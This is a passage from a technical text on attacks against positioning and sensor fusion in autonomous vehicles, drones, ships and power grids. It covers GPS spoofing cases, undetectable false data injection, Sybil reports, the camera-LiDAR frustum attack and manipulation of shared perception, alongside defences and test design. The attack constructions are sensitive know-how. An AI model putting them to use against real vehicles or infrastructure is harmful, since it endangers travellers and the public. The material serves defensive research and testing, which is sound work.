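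The vertical attack is more surprising, because the drone ignored the height that GPS reported and measured its height only with an altimeter. But its Kalman filter used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. If the false climb rate is v, the time between updates is t and the altimeter's weight is K, the error in the estimated height settles at

(1 − K) × v × t / K

With illustrative values of 2 m/s, 0.1 s and 0.02, this comes to 9.8 m. The drone would then hold its estimated height steady while flying almost 10 m too low, even though its altimeter was working. In the trial, the drone dived, and a safety pilot took over and stopped it about 3 m above the ground, according to AIN's *US Investigating Spoofing* (2012).

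Shepard and colleagues concluded that crashing a drone this way isn't difficult but steering it precisely is. For precise steering, the attacker has to know the drone's true position to within metres and predict how its controller will respond.

A year later, Bhatti and Humphreys took control of the course of a 65 m yacht in the Mediterranean. This time a person acted on the false position. The captain was trying to keep the ship within 200 m of a planned line, and the false signals made it seem to drift sideways at 0.5 m/s, as it might in an ocean current. He corrected for the drift, which moved the ship off the line. UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) describes a chart that showed a straight course while the ship's wake curved. An automatic track-keeping system would probably have made the same correction, since it steers by the same GNSS position.

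The researchers used the recorded data to test a detector that compared the GPS position with *dead reckoning*, a position projected from the ship's heading and speed through the water. Neither of these measurements captures the effect of a current, so a false drift of 0.5 m/s looks like a real one. If the comparisons are too frequent, the drift between them is too small to stand out, and if they are too rare, the ship can leave the safe corridor before the next one.

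Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that the best interval for a 200 m limit was about 250 seconds. Even then, with one false alarm a month, the worst attack had a 90% chance of taking the ship past the limit undetected. The chance was 67% with a 3 km limit and close to zero with a 7 km limit. Dead reckoning can therefore protect a ship in the open ocean much better than one entering a harbour.

The trial results matched the calculation. The detector missed the slow drift at all five starting times tested for its comparisons. With a false drift of 2 m/s, it caught the drift in four of the five cases before the error reached 700 m. The yacht's speed log wasn't working, so a constant speed of 15 knots had to be assumed.

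In 1995, the crew and autopilot of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* followed a wrong position until the ship ran aground near Nantucket. The GPS antenna cable had come loose and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, but nobody noticed. By the time the ship grounded, the displayed position was off by 31 km. The cause was a fault, not an attack, and later ships have a backup receiver and clearer warnings of lost signals. Neither helps against spoofing, because both receivers accept the same counterfeit signal and the signal never seems to disappear.

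### Aircraft and ships in 2025 and 2026

Interference with satellite navigation is now routine near several conflict zones. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic control providers, dates the increase in interference affecting aviation to August 2023 and notes that civil aircraft are affected even though they are not the targets.

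The largest count of GPS losses comes from the airline association IATA. According to its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), aircraft in IATA's data programme lost GPS about 1.5 million times in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The rate rose from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025, though late reports may still raise the 2025 figure.

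The number of GNSS signal losses rose 220% from 2021 to 2024, according to a joint announcement by IATA and the European regulator EASA, carried in AviationPros' *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference*. The rate only doubled, which suggests that part of the 220% increase came from recording more flights.

Both figures count lost signals, so they leave out spoofed receivers that kept reporting a false position. IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after exposure to interference.

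A false position can cause an aircraft's navigation system to turn the aircraft off course, according to AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024). The workgroup, which had more than 950 contributors, was more worried about the ground proximity warning, which compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map. *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again*, published by RNTF, a US foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, describes a false "pull up" warning on a Boeing 737 near Tel Aviv in July 2025, after both GPS units failed. The response to the warning was up to the pilots.

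In a more serious case, which Romanian authorities are investigating, an Airbus A319 descending towards Bacău on 2 December 2025 repeatedly reported faults in both GPS units. According to the preliminary account in *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), the aircraft ended up about 4 nautical miles (7.4 km) to the right of the radio beam that marks the approach, while its navigation system still indicated high accuracy. As the crew tried to rejoin the beam, they received a terrain warning and climbed away. The aircraft landed safely about 25 minutes later, according to the Romanian newspaper Deșteptarea. The preliminary account doesn't establish whether the cause was jamming or spoofing, or whether the autopilot was flying, so the case can't yet count as an automated decision based on a false position.

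At sea, the counts come mostly from commercial tracking firms. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports an estimate by the firm Windward that interference disrupted more than 1,100 ships in and near the Gulf on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 1,735 events on 655 ships between then and 3 March. Windward's figure for one day is higher than Lloyd's figure for four, so the firms must define a disrupted ship differently, and neither figure is a reliable total. *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (RNTF, 2026) describes Georgia Tech research that covered a wider area and identified 22 places where spoofing is concentrated.

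Accidents are much rarer than disruptions. Faragher attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to GNSS interference, with a combined cost of about $100 million. The best-known grounding that year was the container ship *MSC Antonia*'s, in the Red Sea in May. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* recounts that the ship's displayed position jumped hundreds of miles south and the disoriented crew ran aground. UK Maritime Trade Operations, which relays security warnings to ships, had received several reports of interference in the area the day before, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. Tracking firms attributed the grounding to spoofing, but Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's owner hasn't confirmed this.

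The 2012 drone is the clearest case of a machine acting on a false position without a person in between. The accounts of the yacht and the *MSC Antonia* instead describe misled crews. The recent counts show that false positions are common in some regions, but they don't measure how an autonomous ship or aircraft would respond.

### Positions that others broadcast

Ships broadcast their identities and positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and aircraft do so through a similar system called ADS-B, so that others can avoid them. If a receiver accepts these positions without checking them, it can have the wrong positions for the ships or aircraft around it even when its own position is correct.

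A broadcast can be false because someone forged it or because the sender was itself spoofed. A digital signature would expose a forger who used another ship's name, but it would not expose a spoofed ship's false position, because the signature on that broadcast would be valid.

Suppose two ships are due to pass 500 m apart. If one broadcasts a position 500 m to the side of its true one, the other may calculate either a collision or a gap of 1 km. An uncrewed ship could then turn to avoid a ship that is not there, perhaps towards a real hazard. A small shift is more dangerous here than a large one because it is harder to detect. Windward reported that the positions of affected ships jumped by an average of 6,300 km in early 2025, which even a crude check would reject.

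Radar measures the positions of other ships relative to one's own without GNSS. Bhatti and Humphreys therefore consider collision avoidance by radar trustworthy during a GNSS attack, though radar can be attacked too. But radar doesn't detect shoals, and a ship that has left its planned corridor may hit one.

Other ships' AIS positions are a weak check on a ship's own position, because AIS data are easy to forge and nearby ships may be receiving the same false signals.

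### Maps and geofences

Self-driving cars typically work out their position from satellite navigation (GNSS) or by matching what their cameras detect to a detailed map, as Zhang and colleagues explain in their 2025 survey. An adversary who alters the map can therefore change the position the car calculates without interfering with any sensor.

The effect of shifting a map depends on which parts move together. Suppose someone shifts every landmark and lane on the map 0.5 m to the left. The car calculates that it is 0.5 m farther left than it is, but it still drives in the middle of the real lane because the mapped lane has moved by the same amount. If only the landmarks move, the car steers 0.5 m too far to the right. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 m can already take a car out of its lane. Comparing the map with GNSS could reveal the harmless shift and the harmful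 one equally well, but only if the GNSS error is less than half a metre.

A *geofence* is a boundary, stored as coordinates, where the rules change. Drones use geofences to stay out of airports, for example. An adversary can change the stored boundary or, more easily, the drone's estimate of its position. Xu, Han and colleagues cite an attack in which a false position inside a no-fly zone forced a drone to land. A false position outside the zone would let a drone fly into it.

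A small position error can change a vehicle's decision when the vehicle is close to a boundary. A drone flying 30 m outside a geofence lands if its reported position shifts 31 m towards the fence, but the same shift has no effect on a drone 200 m away. Ships near a border can be affected in the same way. Faragher mentions speculation that Iran has used spoofing to make crews believe their ships were still outside its waters after the ships had entered them.

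A signature on the map file can show only that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it. The map may still be out of date, and the signature gives no protection when the map is right but the system's estimated position is wrong.

### Misaligned sensors

If the software's figure for the angle of a sensor is wrong by θ, an object straight ahead at distance d appears to one side by

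sideways error = d × sin θ

An angular error of 1 degree shifts the calculated position of an object 50 m ahead sideways by 50 × 0.01745, or about 0.87 m. The object's distance along the road changes by less than 1 cm, so a check on that distance would not detect the error.

An error of this kind can also make a stationary object seem to move. If a car approaches a stationary lorry at 20 m/s with its radar misaligned by 1 degree, the sideways error in the lorry's position shrinks from 1.75 m at 100 m to 0.87 m at 50 m. The lorry seems to slide sideways at 0.35 m/s, which tracking software could take for the start of a lane change. If the sensor is instead tilted up or down by 1 degree, the error is in height. A bridge 5 m above the road and 100 m away could seem to be only 3.25 m above it, low enough to seem to block a tall lorry.

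An adversary could cause this by knocking the sensor, altering its stored calibration or sending a false transform of the kind described for ROS. SPARTA lists skewed calibrations among the subtle effects of spoofing on spacecraft. An adversary could also spoof the satellite signals used to find a ship's heading. Many ships now use a satellite compass, which relies solely on a pair of GNSS receivers. A spoofed heading rotates everything the ship's radar places on the chart.

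Ordinary ship compasses depend on GNSS only slightly. Bhatti and Humphreys estimate that position errors of tens of kilometres would change their readings by about a degree. This error hardly matters for steering, but it shifts a radar echo 20 km away by about 350 m on the chart.

Comparing the observed positions of several objects with their positions on a map can distinguish the three errors. The table gives the sideways difference for fixed objects at three distances.

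| Error | At 10 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own position is 1 m too far to one side | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| One object, at 50 m, has a false position | None | 1 m | None |
| The sensor's assumed angle is wrong by 1 degree | 0.17 m | 0.87 m | 1.75 m |

An error in the car's estimate of its own heading produces the same pattern as a misaligned sensor, except that it affects every sensor at once. If two sensors agree with each other but disagree with the map, the error is therefore probably in the heading or the map. Some systems recalibrate their sensors while driving. This corrects misalignment from ordinary knocks, but the system may also adopt an adversary's false angle if the readings used for calibration are false.

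### Defences and their gaps

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has begun to authenticate its civil signals. Its first authentication service, OSNMA, adds a digital signature to the navigation data, which include the satellites' positions and clock corrections. The initial service was declared on 24 July 2025, according to *From Testing to Operations* by EUSPA, the EU's space agency. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that EUSPA also plans to authenticate navigation data from GPS satellites.

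OSNMA makes a satellite's message harder to forge. Like other signatures, however, it doesn't cover the arrival time, so an adversary can still shift the position a receiver calculates by rebroadcasting genuine signals late. IALA's *Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, from the international organisation for aids to navigation, adds that OSNMA helps detect spoofing but doesn't prevent it or protect against jamming.

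A second Galileo service is meant to authenticate the timing as well. It encrypts part of the signal so that a forger can't predict it. The receiver stores a sample and checks it a little later against a code sequence that Galileo publishes in protected form. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* dates the first tests to 3 December 2025. *Beyond OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2026) gives target dates of the second half of 2026 for encrypting the signal on every satellite and early 2027 for the initial service declaration.

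The checks come 30 seconds apart, and a car at 20 m/s travels 600 m in that time. This interval is much shorter than the five minutes that Shepard and colleagues expected of the GPS proposals in 2012, but it is still too long to protect a single braking decision. An adversary can also still rebroadcast signals, since repeating a signal doesn't require predicting it. The rebroadcast signals all arrive late, so a receiver with a good independent clock might notice the jump in its apparent clock error.

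Another defense uses several antennas to check the directions signals come from. True signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while counterfeit signals from a single transmitter all arrive from one direction. Two antennas a short distance apart can detect this difference. Bhatti and Humphreys recommend this for ships, which have room for the equipment, but small drones may not have room. An adversary with transmitters in several places could imitate the spread of directions, though with much more effort. Extra receivers add little if they don't compare directions, because they all accept the same false signals.

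A receiver can also look for signals that are unusually strong or distorted. But a strength check can miss a counterfeit only slightly stronger than the true signal, and reflections from buildings can resemble the distortion a counterfeit causes.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so they are good at revealing a sudden false jump in position. However, their errors accumulate. A constant error of b in the measured acceleration causes a position error of ½ × b × t² after time t. If b is 0.01 m/s², the error is 18 m after a minute and 1.8 km after ten minutes. An attack that shifts the position no faster than this is hard to distinguish from ordinary drift. Filters such as ArduPilot's also use GNSS to correct the inertial sensors, so a slow attack can distort the inertial measurements used to detect it.

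A system can check its position by comparing camera, LiDAR or radar data with a map. This works best near distinctive fixed objects. It fails if the map is wrong, over open water or, for cameras, in thick fog. Along a row of identical lamp posts, a position that is off by exactly one post can match the map as well as the true position does. Bhatti and Humphreys found that on ships the comparison is often poor even in normal conditions, because tides change the shoreline and charts lack detail, and many crews don't trust it.

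All of these methods can at best detect a false position. The system then needs another way to navigate or a safe way to stop. If a drone lands at every alarm, an adversary can easily bring it down by triggering one.

### Testing for false positions

Tests should shift the system's own position, one object's position and one sensor's alignment separately before combining the shifts. If a tester shifts everything at once, a vulnerable system may pass because the errors can cancel, as they did when the landmarks and the lane moved together.

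The effect of a false position depends as much on where the drone starts as on the size and direction of the shift. A test that moves a drone's estimated position 10 m towards a geofence has no effect if the drone is 100 m away, whatever its defences. In an undefended system, runs that start 5 m and 15 m outside the fence should give different results, because the shift crosses the fence only in the first. A 10 m shift at 30 degrees to the fence brings the estimated position only 5 m closer to it.

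For object positions, the equivalent boundary is often the edge of the car's lane. Suppose the software brakes for any object within 1.75 m of the car's centre line, and a parked car is 2.5 m from it. A false shift of 0.87 m towards the line makes the software brake. A 1 degree sensor misalignment causes this shift at 50 m, but at 10 m the same shift would take 5 degrees, so a close-range alignment test would miss the problem.

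Testers should apply each shift both gradually and abruptly. Some abrupt runs should begin with a loss of signal, because the gate is wider afterwards and may accept what it would normally reject. The runs should also continue after the false signals stop, because a test that ends with the attack would miss a problem such as an aircraft receiver taking more than 30 minutes to recover.

On 29 January 2026, at least seven ships near Los Angeles showed false jumps in position, one with a speed of more than 100 knots, and problems were also reported on aircraft in the area. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) quotes the harbour safety committee's minutes, which give a GPS test as the likely cause. Most countries restrict broadcasting on satellite navigation frequencies. Testers should instead work in a shielded chamber, feed simulated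 signals to the receiver through a cable, or simulate the whole system.

The point at which a tester introduces a false position limits what the test can measure. Replacing the receiver's output is the simplest method and is enough to study the planner's response, but it bypasses every defence in the receiver. Sending false signals to the receiver through a cable lets it check signatures and signal strength, but not the direction from which signals arrive. A test of several antennas therefore needs a chamber, or a simulator that reproduces the differences between the signals reaching each antenna.

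Shepard and colleagues proposed that a drone should count as resistant to spoofing if, in each of four standard laboratory attacks, it is either unaffected or detects the attack. That is a useful minimum, but the yacht's detector would have passed a test using the fast attack even though it missed the slow one. A stricter test would measure how far the system actually was from the nearest boundary when it detected the attack, then check that its fallback keeps it on the right side of that boundary.

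## Making several sources agree on something false

Many of the defences described so far compare one source with another, such as a LiDAR with inertial sensors or a satellite position with a map. An adversary can defeat this by making the sources agree on a false value. Each report may then look normal, and the system errs by concluding too much from their agreement.

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they can err independently. Suppose a radar and a camera each report a lorry that isn't there in 1% of scenes. If their errors are independent, both report one in only 0.01% of scenes. But if every false lorry has a cause that affects both sensors, both report it in 1% of scenes, and checking the second sensor doesn't help detect the error. An adversary can create such shared errors by falsifying several real sources together, inventing extra sources, or sending one report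 along several paths so that the copies look separate.

### Coordinated errors that leave no residual

The classic analysis of coordinated falsification concerns power grids. A control centre estimates the state of the grid from meter readings, using the model

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities, e is the list of meter errors, and the matrix H gives the effect of each unknown on each reading. The best-fitting estimate is

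x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives accurate meters more weight. The control centre then calculates the *residual*, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. It assumes that some readings are bad if the residual is too large.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an adversary can change the estimate without changing the residual. The adversary picks any error c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

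(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH cancels to the identity. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate is wrong by exactly c, and an alarm based on the residual responds as if nothing had happened, however large c is.

When three equally accurate sensors measure the distance to a lorry, H is a column of three ones and the estimate is the average of their readings. The table shows what happens when an adversary adds 10 m to some or all of the readings.

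| Sensors falsified | Readings (m) | Estimate (m) | Residuals (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1, 44.9, 45.0 | 45.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 |
| All three | 55.1, 54.9, 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 |
| One | 55.1, 44.9, 45.0 | 48.3 | 6.8, −3.4, −3.3 |
| Two | 55.1, 54.9, 45.0 | 51.7 | 3.4, 3.2, −6.7 |

In the last row, the only sensor with a true reading has the largest residual. A common repair discards the reading with the largest residual and estimates again. Here it would discard the true reading and estimate 55 m, so two false readings out of three are enough to defeat it.

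When sensors measure different things, the adversary has to change only the readings that depend on the quantity being falsified. Suppose satellite navigation gives a car's position, a roadside camera gives a lorry's position, and the car's radar gives the gap between them. To make the lorry seem 10 m farther away, the adversary adds 10 m to both the lorry's position from the camera and the radar range, and leaves the car's satellite position unchanged.

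In general, with m readings and n unknowns, an adversary who controls any m − n + 1 readings can carry out at least one undetectable attack. The other n − 1 readings each place one condition on c, and n − 1 conditions are too few to force all n of its components to zero. In the lorry example, controlling any two of the three readings is enough.

In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an adversary could usually give one chosen quantity a specific false value by altering the readings of only 10 meters. The adversary has to know H, the matrix that relates the grid's state to its meter readings, and alter the readings before the control centre uses them. The proof that the altered readings escape detection relies on a linear approximation of how power flows.

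Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that residual tests can also fail with a more accurate nonlinear model if the false readings obey the physics of the grid. When h(x) replaces Hx, adding h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings gives the false state x̂ + c the same residual that the estimate x̂ had before. This attack is harder than the linear one because the adversary needs a good idea of x̂ as well as the model.

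The same construction works on Melbourne's pedestrian counters, where the false counts describe a consistent but fictitious flow of people. The junction rule that Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tested more than halved the maximum damage an adversary could do through one counter, but reduced the maximum damage by only 19% when the adversary controlled a third of the counters.

### How many corrupt sources a system can tolerate

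The median of several readings stays within the range of the honest ones as long as fewer than half are corrupt. If three honest sensors read 44.9, 45.0 and 45.1 m and two corrupt ones read 55 m, the median is 45.1 m. If one of the honest sensors is also corrupted, the median can jump to 55 m. To tolerate q corrupt sensors, a system therefore needs at least 2q + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity at the same time. The honest readings must also be close together, because the adversary can still push the median to either end of their range.

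Most systems have sensors that measure different quantities, so a majority of uncorrupted sensors isn't enough to guarantee correct readings. Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a lorry and two measure its sideways position. If an adversary corrupts one of those two, four of the five sensors are uncorrupted, but the system still can't determine which sideways position is right.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the exact condition under which a linear system can recover its true state when any q of its sensors are corrupt. Any two different states must produce different readings, over time, on more than 2q sensors. Equivalently, if any 2q sensors are removed, the rest must still determine the state. Li and colleagues set the same condition for their estimator.

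To see why the number is 2q, suppose states A and B produce different readings in only 2q sensors. If the true state is A, an adversary can make q of those sensors read as they would in state B. If the true state is B, the adversary can make the other q read as they would in state A. The data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which state is true.

Detecting corruption takes less redundancy than correcting it. To go undetected, an attacker who can corrupt up to q sensors must change every reading that would distinguish the false state from the true one. Detection therefore only requires that the two states produce different readings in more than q sensors. With three sensors that measure the same range, a system can detect corruption in up to two of them but correct it in only one.

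Readings taken over time can reveal quantities that a sensor doesn't measure directly. For example, a series of position readings gives evidence of an object's speed, though speed readings can't show where the object started.

The proof by Fawzi and colleagues places no limit on the size of the false values, but it assumes a known linear system, no sensor noise, and a fixed set of corrupt sensors. With noise, an error about as small as the noise can remain. They justify the fixed set by arguing that it usually takes much longer to gain control of a sensor than to estimate the state. This argument doesn't cover an adversary who already controls several sensors and uses them in turn.

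Some systems can't meet the condition. The Melbourne counters cover only 1.18% of the city's walkable street segments, so their readings don't determine the flow everywhere, even when no counter is corrupt. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues point out that a guarantee for "fewer than half" corrupt sensors therefore gives no protection in such a network.

### One report counted five times

Sensor fusion normally weights a report by the inverse of its variance. If five independent reports each have a variance of 1 m², their average has a variance of 0.2 m². If the five are copies of one report, the variance is still 1 m², but a system that treats them as independent calculates 0.2 m² and gives them, together, five times the weight of one honest source with the same variance.

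Suppose the copied report gives 55 m and the genuine one correctly gives 45 m. The fused estimate is (5 × 55 + 45) / 6 = 53.3 m. The system calculates a typical error of 0.4 m, but the actual error is 8.3 m. If the system recognised the copies and counted them as one report, the estimate would be 50 m.

False confidence can also make the system reject later corrections. For example, a copied report might be only 4 m off, and the system might use a gate of three standard deviations. With the correct variance of 1 m², the gate extends 4.2 m from the estimate and accepts a genuine reading, but the claimed variance of 0.2 m² narrows it to 3.3 m, so it rejects the same reading.

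Double counting happens without an adversary too. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes "rumors" in sensor networks, which arise when nodes unknowingly pass on the same data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that reusing information from a map can make a system overconfident in the same way. An adversary who controls one car can exploit double counting by reporting a false obstacle to honest neighbours that forward the report. Each forwarded copy may then carry a valid signature from an honest car.

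Sources can also share only part of their error. If n equally accurate sources have errors with a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, five sources are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of sources is worth more than two.

*Covariance intersection* is a way to combine estimates when their correlation is unknown. For two estimates with covariance matrices P_A and P_B, it calculates the combined covariance P from

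P⁻¹ = ωP_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹

where ω is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to keep P small. Because the two weights add up to 1, the system never counts the same information twice. If both estimates have a variance of 1 m², the result also has a variance of 1 m², whatever ω is. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses this pair to show the danger of assuming independence, which would halve the variance even if one estimate were a copy of the other.

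The drawback is that independent sources no longer reduce the claimed error as much as they should. Five independent sensors that could justify a variance of 0.2 m² are still assigned 1 m². *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) describes this kind of result as an "overpessimistic but computable bound". The larger variance also widens the gate, which lets in larger false readings.

The loss is smaller when each sensor is accurate in a different direction. Suppose a radar has a variance of 0.04 m² in distance and 4 m² sideways, while a camera has the reverse. Assuming the sensors' errors are independent gives a combined variance of about 0.04 m² in both directions. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives about 0.08 m², far below the 4 m² each sensor has in its weaker direction.

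Covariance intersection gives limited protection against deliberate copying. If it weights the five copies and the honest report equally, it removes the false confidence, but the estimate is still 53.3 m. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that the method's guarantee also requires every source to report its own error accurately or overstate it. An adversary can break this condition by making a source understate its error. To remove the extra weight, the system has to identify the original measurement behind each copy, for example by requiring the first sensor to sign it with a number that others can't change.

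### Invented vehicles in traffic data

The corruption limits above assume a fixed list of sources. If an adversary can add names to the list, no fixed number of honest sources guarantees a majority. Adding names in this way is called a *Sybil attack*.

Suppose a navigation service estimates traffic speed from reports sent by vehicles on a 1 km road. Four honest cars report 15 m/s, and one adversary reports 2 m/s under 20 names. The average falls to 4.2 m/s, and the median falls further, to 2 m/s, because most of the reports come from the adversary. Using the median, the service predicts a journey of more than eight minutes instead of 67 seconds, and may send other vehicles down another road.

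Signatures help only if they limit how many identities one participant can use. If each car holds several valid identities to protect its driver's privacy, an adversary could use them all at once. Physical checks can also help, because twenty real cars should be visible to nearby cameras and shouldn't all transmit from the same spot. These checks take more work than counting identities, and they don't work where no trusted sensor covers the road.

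### When a camera confirms a false LiDAR reading

An adversary only needs to corrupt the sensors that can measure the change. A single camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so moving the object along the camera's line of sight changes the LiDAR readings but barely changes the image. In the notation above, the camera's part of Hc is close to zero.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the *frustum attack*. A frustum is the pyramid-shaped region that spreads out from the camera through the edges of an object's box in the image. The adversary uses a laser to place false LiDAR points inside this region, in front of or behind a real car. The fusion software may then match the false points to the camera's picture of the real car. The attack works because the two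 sensors seem to agree, even though the adversary has changed only the LiDAR data.

In one simulated example, a real car 25 m away produced 238 points, but 20 false points about 7 m behind it made the software place the car there instead. In the image, a car 1.8 m wide at 25 m looks as wide as one 2.3 m wide at 32 m, so the car's apparent size is only weak evidence against the false distance.

False points placed without regard to the camera rarely worked against three of the four camera-LiDAR programs tested on recorded data, with success rates generally below 5%. They worked more often against the fourth, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. When the points were inside a frustum, almost every car between 15 and 40 m away was vulnerable in all the programs. A car counted as vulnerable if at least one tested combination of distance and number of points produced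 a false object, so the chance that a single attempt works could be much lower.

The experimenters also showed with real equipment that a laser behind a parked car could move a cluster of false points nearer or farther. They repeated this with the target car moving, but not with the victim and the laser moving as well. Pajic's *Securing Autonomy for Contested World* summarises simulator tests in which the Apollo driving software tracked a false car accelerating towards the vehicle, and a real car that seemed to accelerate away.

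Hallyburton and Pajic later compared two defences in *Securing Autonomous Vehicles Under Partial-Information Attacks*. The first kept a separate score for how well each sensor supported an object, but the frustum attack still succeeded. The second used the camera image alone to estimate each object's distance. Without such an estimate, the camera data can't contradict the LiDAR's distance measurement. This defence tracked objects separately with each sensor before combining the tracks, and it produced fewer false tracks under the frustum attack.

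A physical object can deceive a camera and a LiDAR sensor at once. Hallyburton and colleagues describe earlier work that optimised an object's shape and texture against a camera model and a LiDAR model together, so that a car could fail to detect it and crash into it. Comparing the two sensors doesn't reveal the object because both miss it. Designing the object required access to the car's models or very similar ones, whereas the frustum attack requires only the rough position of a real car.

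### Perception shared among vehicles

In *collaborative perception*, vehicles exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. They can share raw measurements, detections, or *feature maps*, the grids of numbers that a neural network calculates before it detects objects. A malicious participant can send false data under its own valid identity, so checking the signature doesn't reveal that the data is false.

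Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, attacked systems that share feature maps. Earlier attacks mostly added or removed whole objects, which other vehicles' data can contradict. Their attack instead shifted a real car's apparent position by at most 0.5 m in each frame, over three frames. If the false sideways shift grows to 0.5 m in 0.3 seconds, the car seems to move sideways at 1.7 m/s. At that speed, a two-second prediction would shift the car by 3.3 m, about the width of a lane.

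A majority of honest vehicles gives little protection if a source can increase its own weight. The honest vehicles' feature maps still showed the car in its true place, and at first they outweighed the attacker's. The attacker then strengthened its own features. In one example, the detected box's overlap score with the false position rose from 0.31 at normal feature strength to 0.71 at 1.5 times that strength.

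In closed-loop simulations, the attack caused needless braking in 9 of 12 cases (75%) where it shifted the perceived position of a neighbouring car towards the victim's lane. When it shifted the perceived position of an approaching car away, it increased the risk of a collision in 4 of 10 cases (40%). With so few cases, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95% for needless braking and from 12% to 74% for increased collision risk. The attacker had a copy of the perception model, which is realistic if all the vehicles use the same one.

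Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. One checks for areas larger than about 2.7 m² where vehicles' data conflict about whether the road is occupied, but a half-metre shift usually creates a smaller area of conflict. Others measure the difference over the whole feature map, but the attack changes less than 0.3% of the map's locations.

Zhang and colleagues propose checking only the objects that could affect the vehicle's next decision. Their method compares the shared detection with the vehicle's own, then examines the features around any object on which the two disagree. It detected 58–84% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The method relies on the vehicle's own view of the object, so it offers less protection for objects hidden from the vehicle, which are the main reason to share data.

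### Weighting sources by trust

A system can also estimate which sources are reliable. Hallyburton and Pajic designed MATE, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, for a city where vehicles and roadside sensors send their detections to a central computer. MATE uses LiDAR data to work out which areas each participant can see, then compares the objects the participant should detect with those it reports. If MATE ignored hidden areas, it would lower its trust in an uncompromised car for failing to report a pedestrian behind a bus.

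Each comparison updates a probability distribution for trust between 0 and 1. A simple rule of this kind gives

trust = (1 + agreements) / (2 + agreements + disagreements)

A new source starts with a trust score of 0.5, which rises to 0.99 after 98 agreements. If the source then sends ten false reports and other sources contradict all of them, its score falls only to 0.90. At ten reports a second, this takes one second, during which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 20 m. A source with a good history can therefore remain highly trusted when it turns malicious at the critical moment. MATE allows trust to change over time, but forgetting old behaviour faster also makes trust more sensitive to ordinary errors.

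The system then weights each source by its trust. If an honest source with a trust of 0.9 reports 45 m and a suspect one with a trust of 0.1 reports 55 m, the trust-weighted average is 46 m. Pajic describes versions of this weighting for Kalman filters and covariance intersection.

In simulation, MATE removed 94% of the extra error that attacks caused in the shared picture of the road. It identified compromised participants with nearly 90% accuracy, but that accuracy could still produce many false alarms. If one car in 100 is malicious and the detector misclassifies 10% of both malicious and honest cars, it wrongly flags about ten honest cars for each malicious one it catches.

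MATE was also among the defences that detected fewer than 13% of the half-metre shifts in tests by Zhang and colleagues, so its success against larger errors may not carry over to small ones. Trust also depends on agreement with other trusted sources, so a large enough group of colluding sources can make one another appear trustworthy. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack that turns similar consistency checks against an honest vehicle.

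### Testing for false agreement

A test that corrupts one sensor at a time can't show how a system responds when several sensors agree on something false. For example, if a car takes the median of five estimates of the distance to a lorry, such a test can't show what the car does when three of them give the same wrong distance. Testers should corrupt sources in groups that could fail together because they share a supplier, network, clock or physical principle.

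| Source | Supplier | Network | Clock | Physical principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front radar | A | Bus 1 | Sensor clock | Radio echo |
| Corner radar | A | Bus 1 | Sensor clock | Radio echo |
| LiDAR | B | Bus 2 | Sensor clock | Light echo |
| Camera | A | Bus 2 | Sensor clock | Image |
| Lorry's broadcast | C | Radio link | Satellite time | Satellite position |

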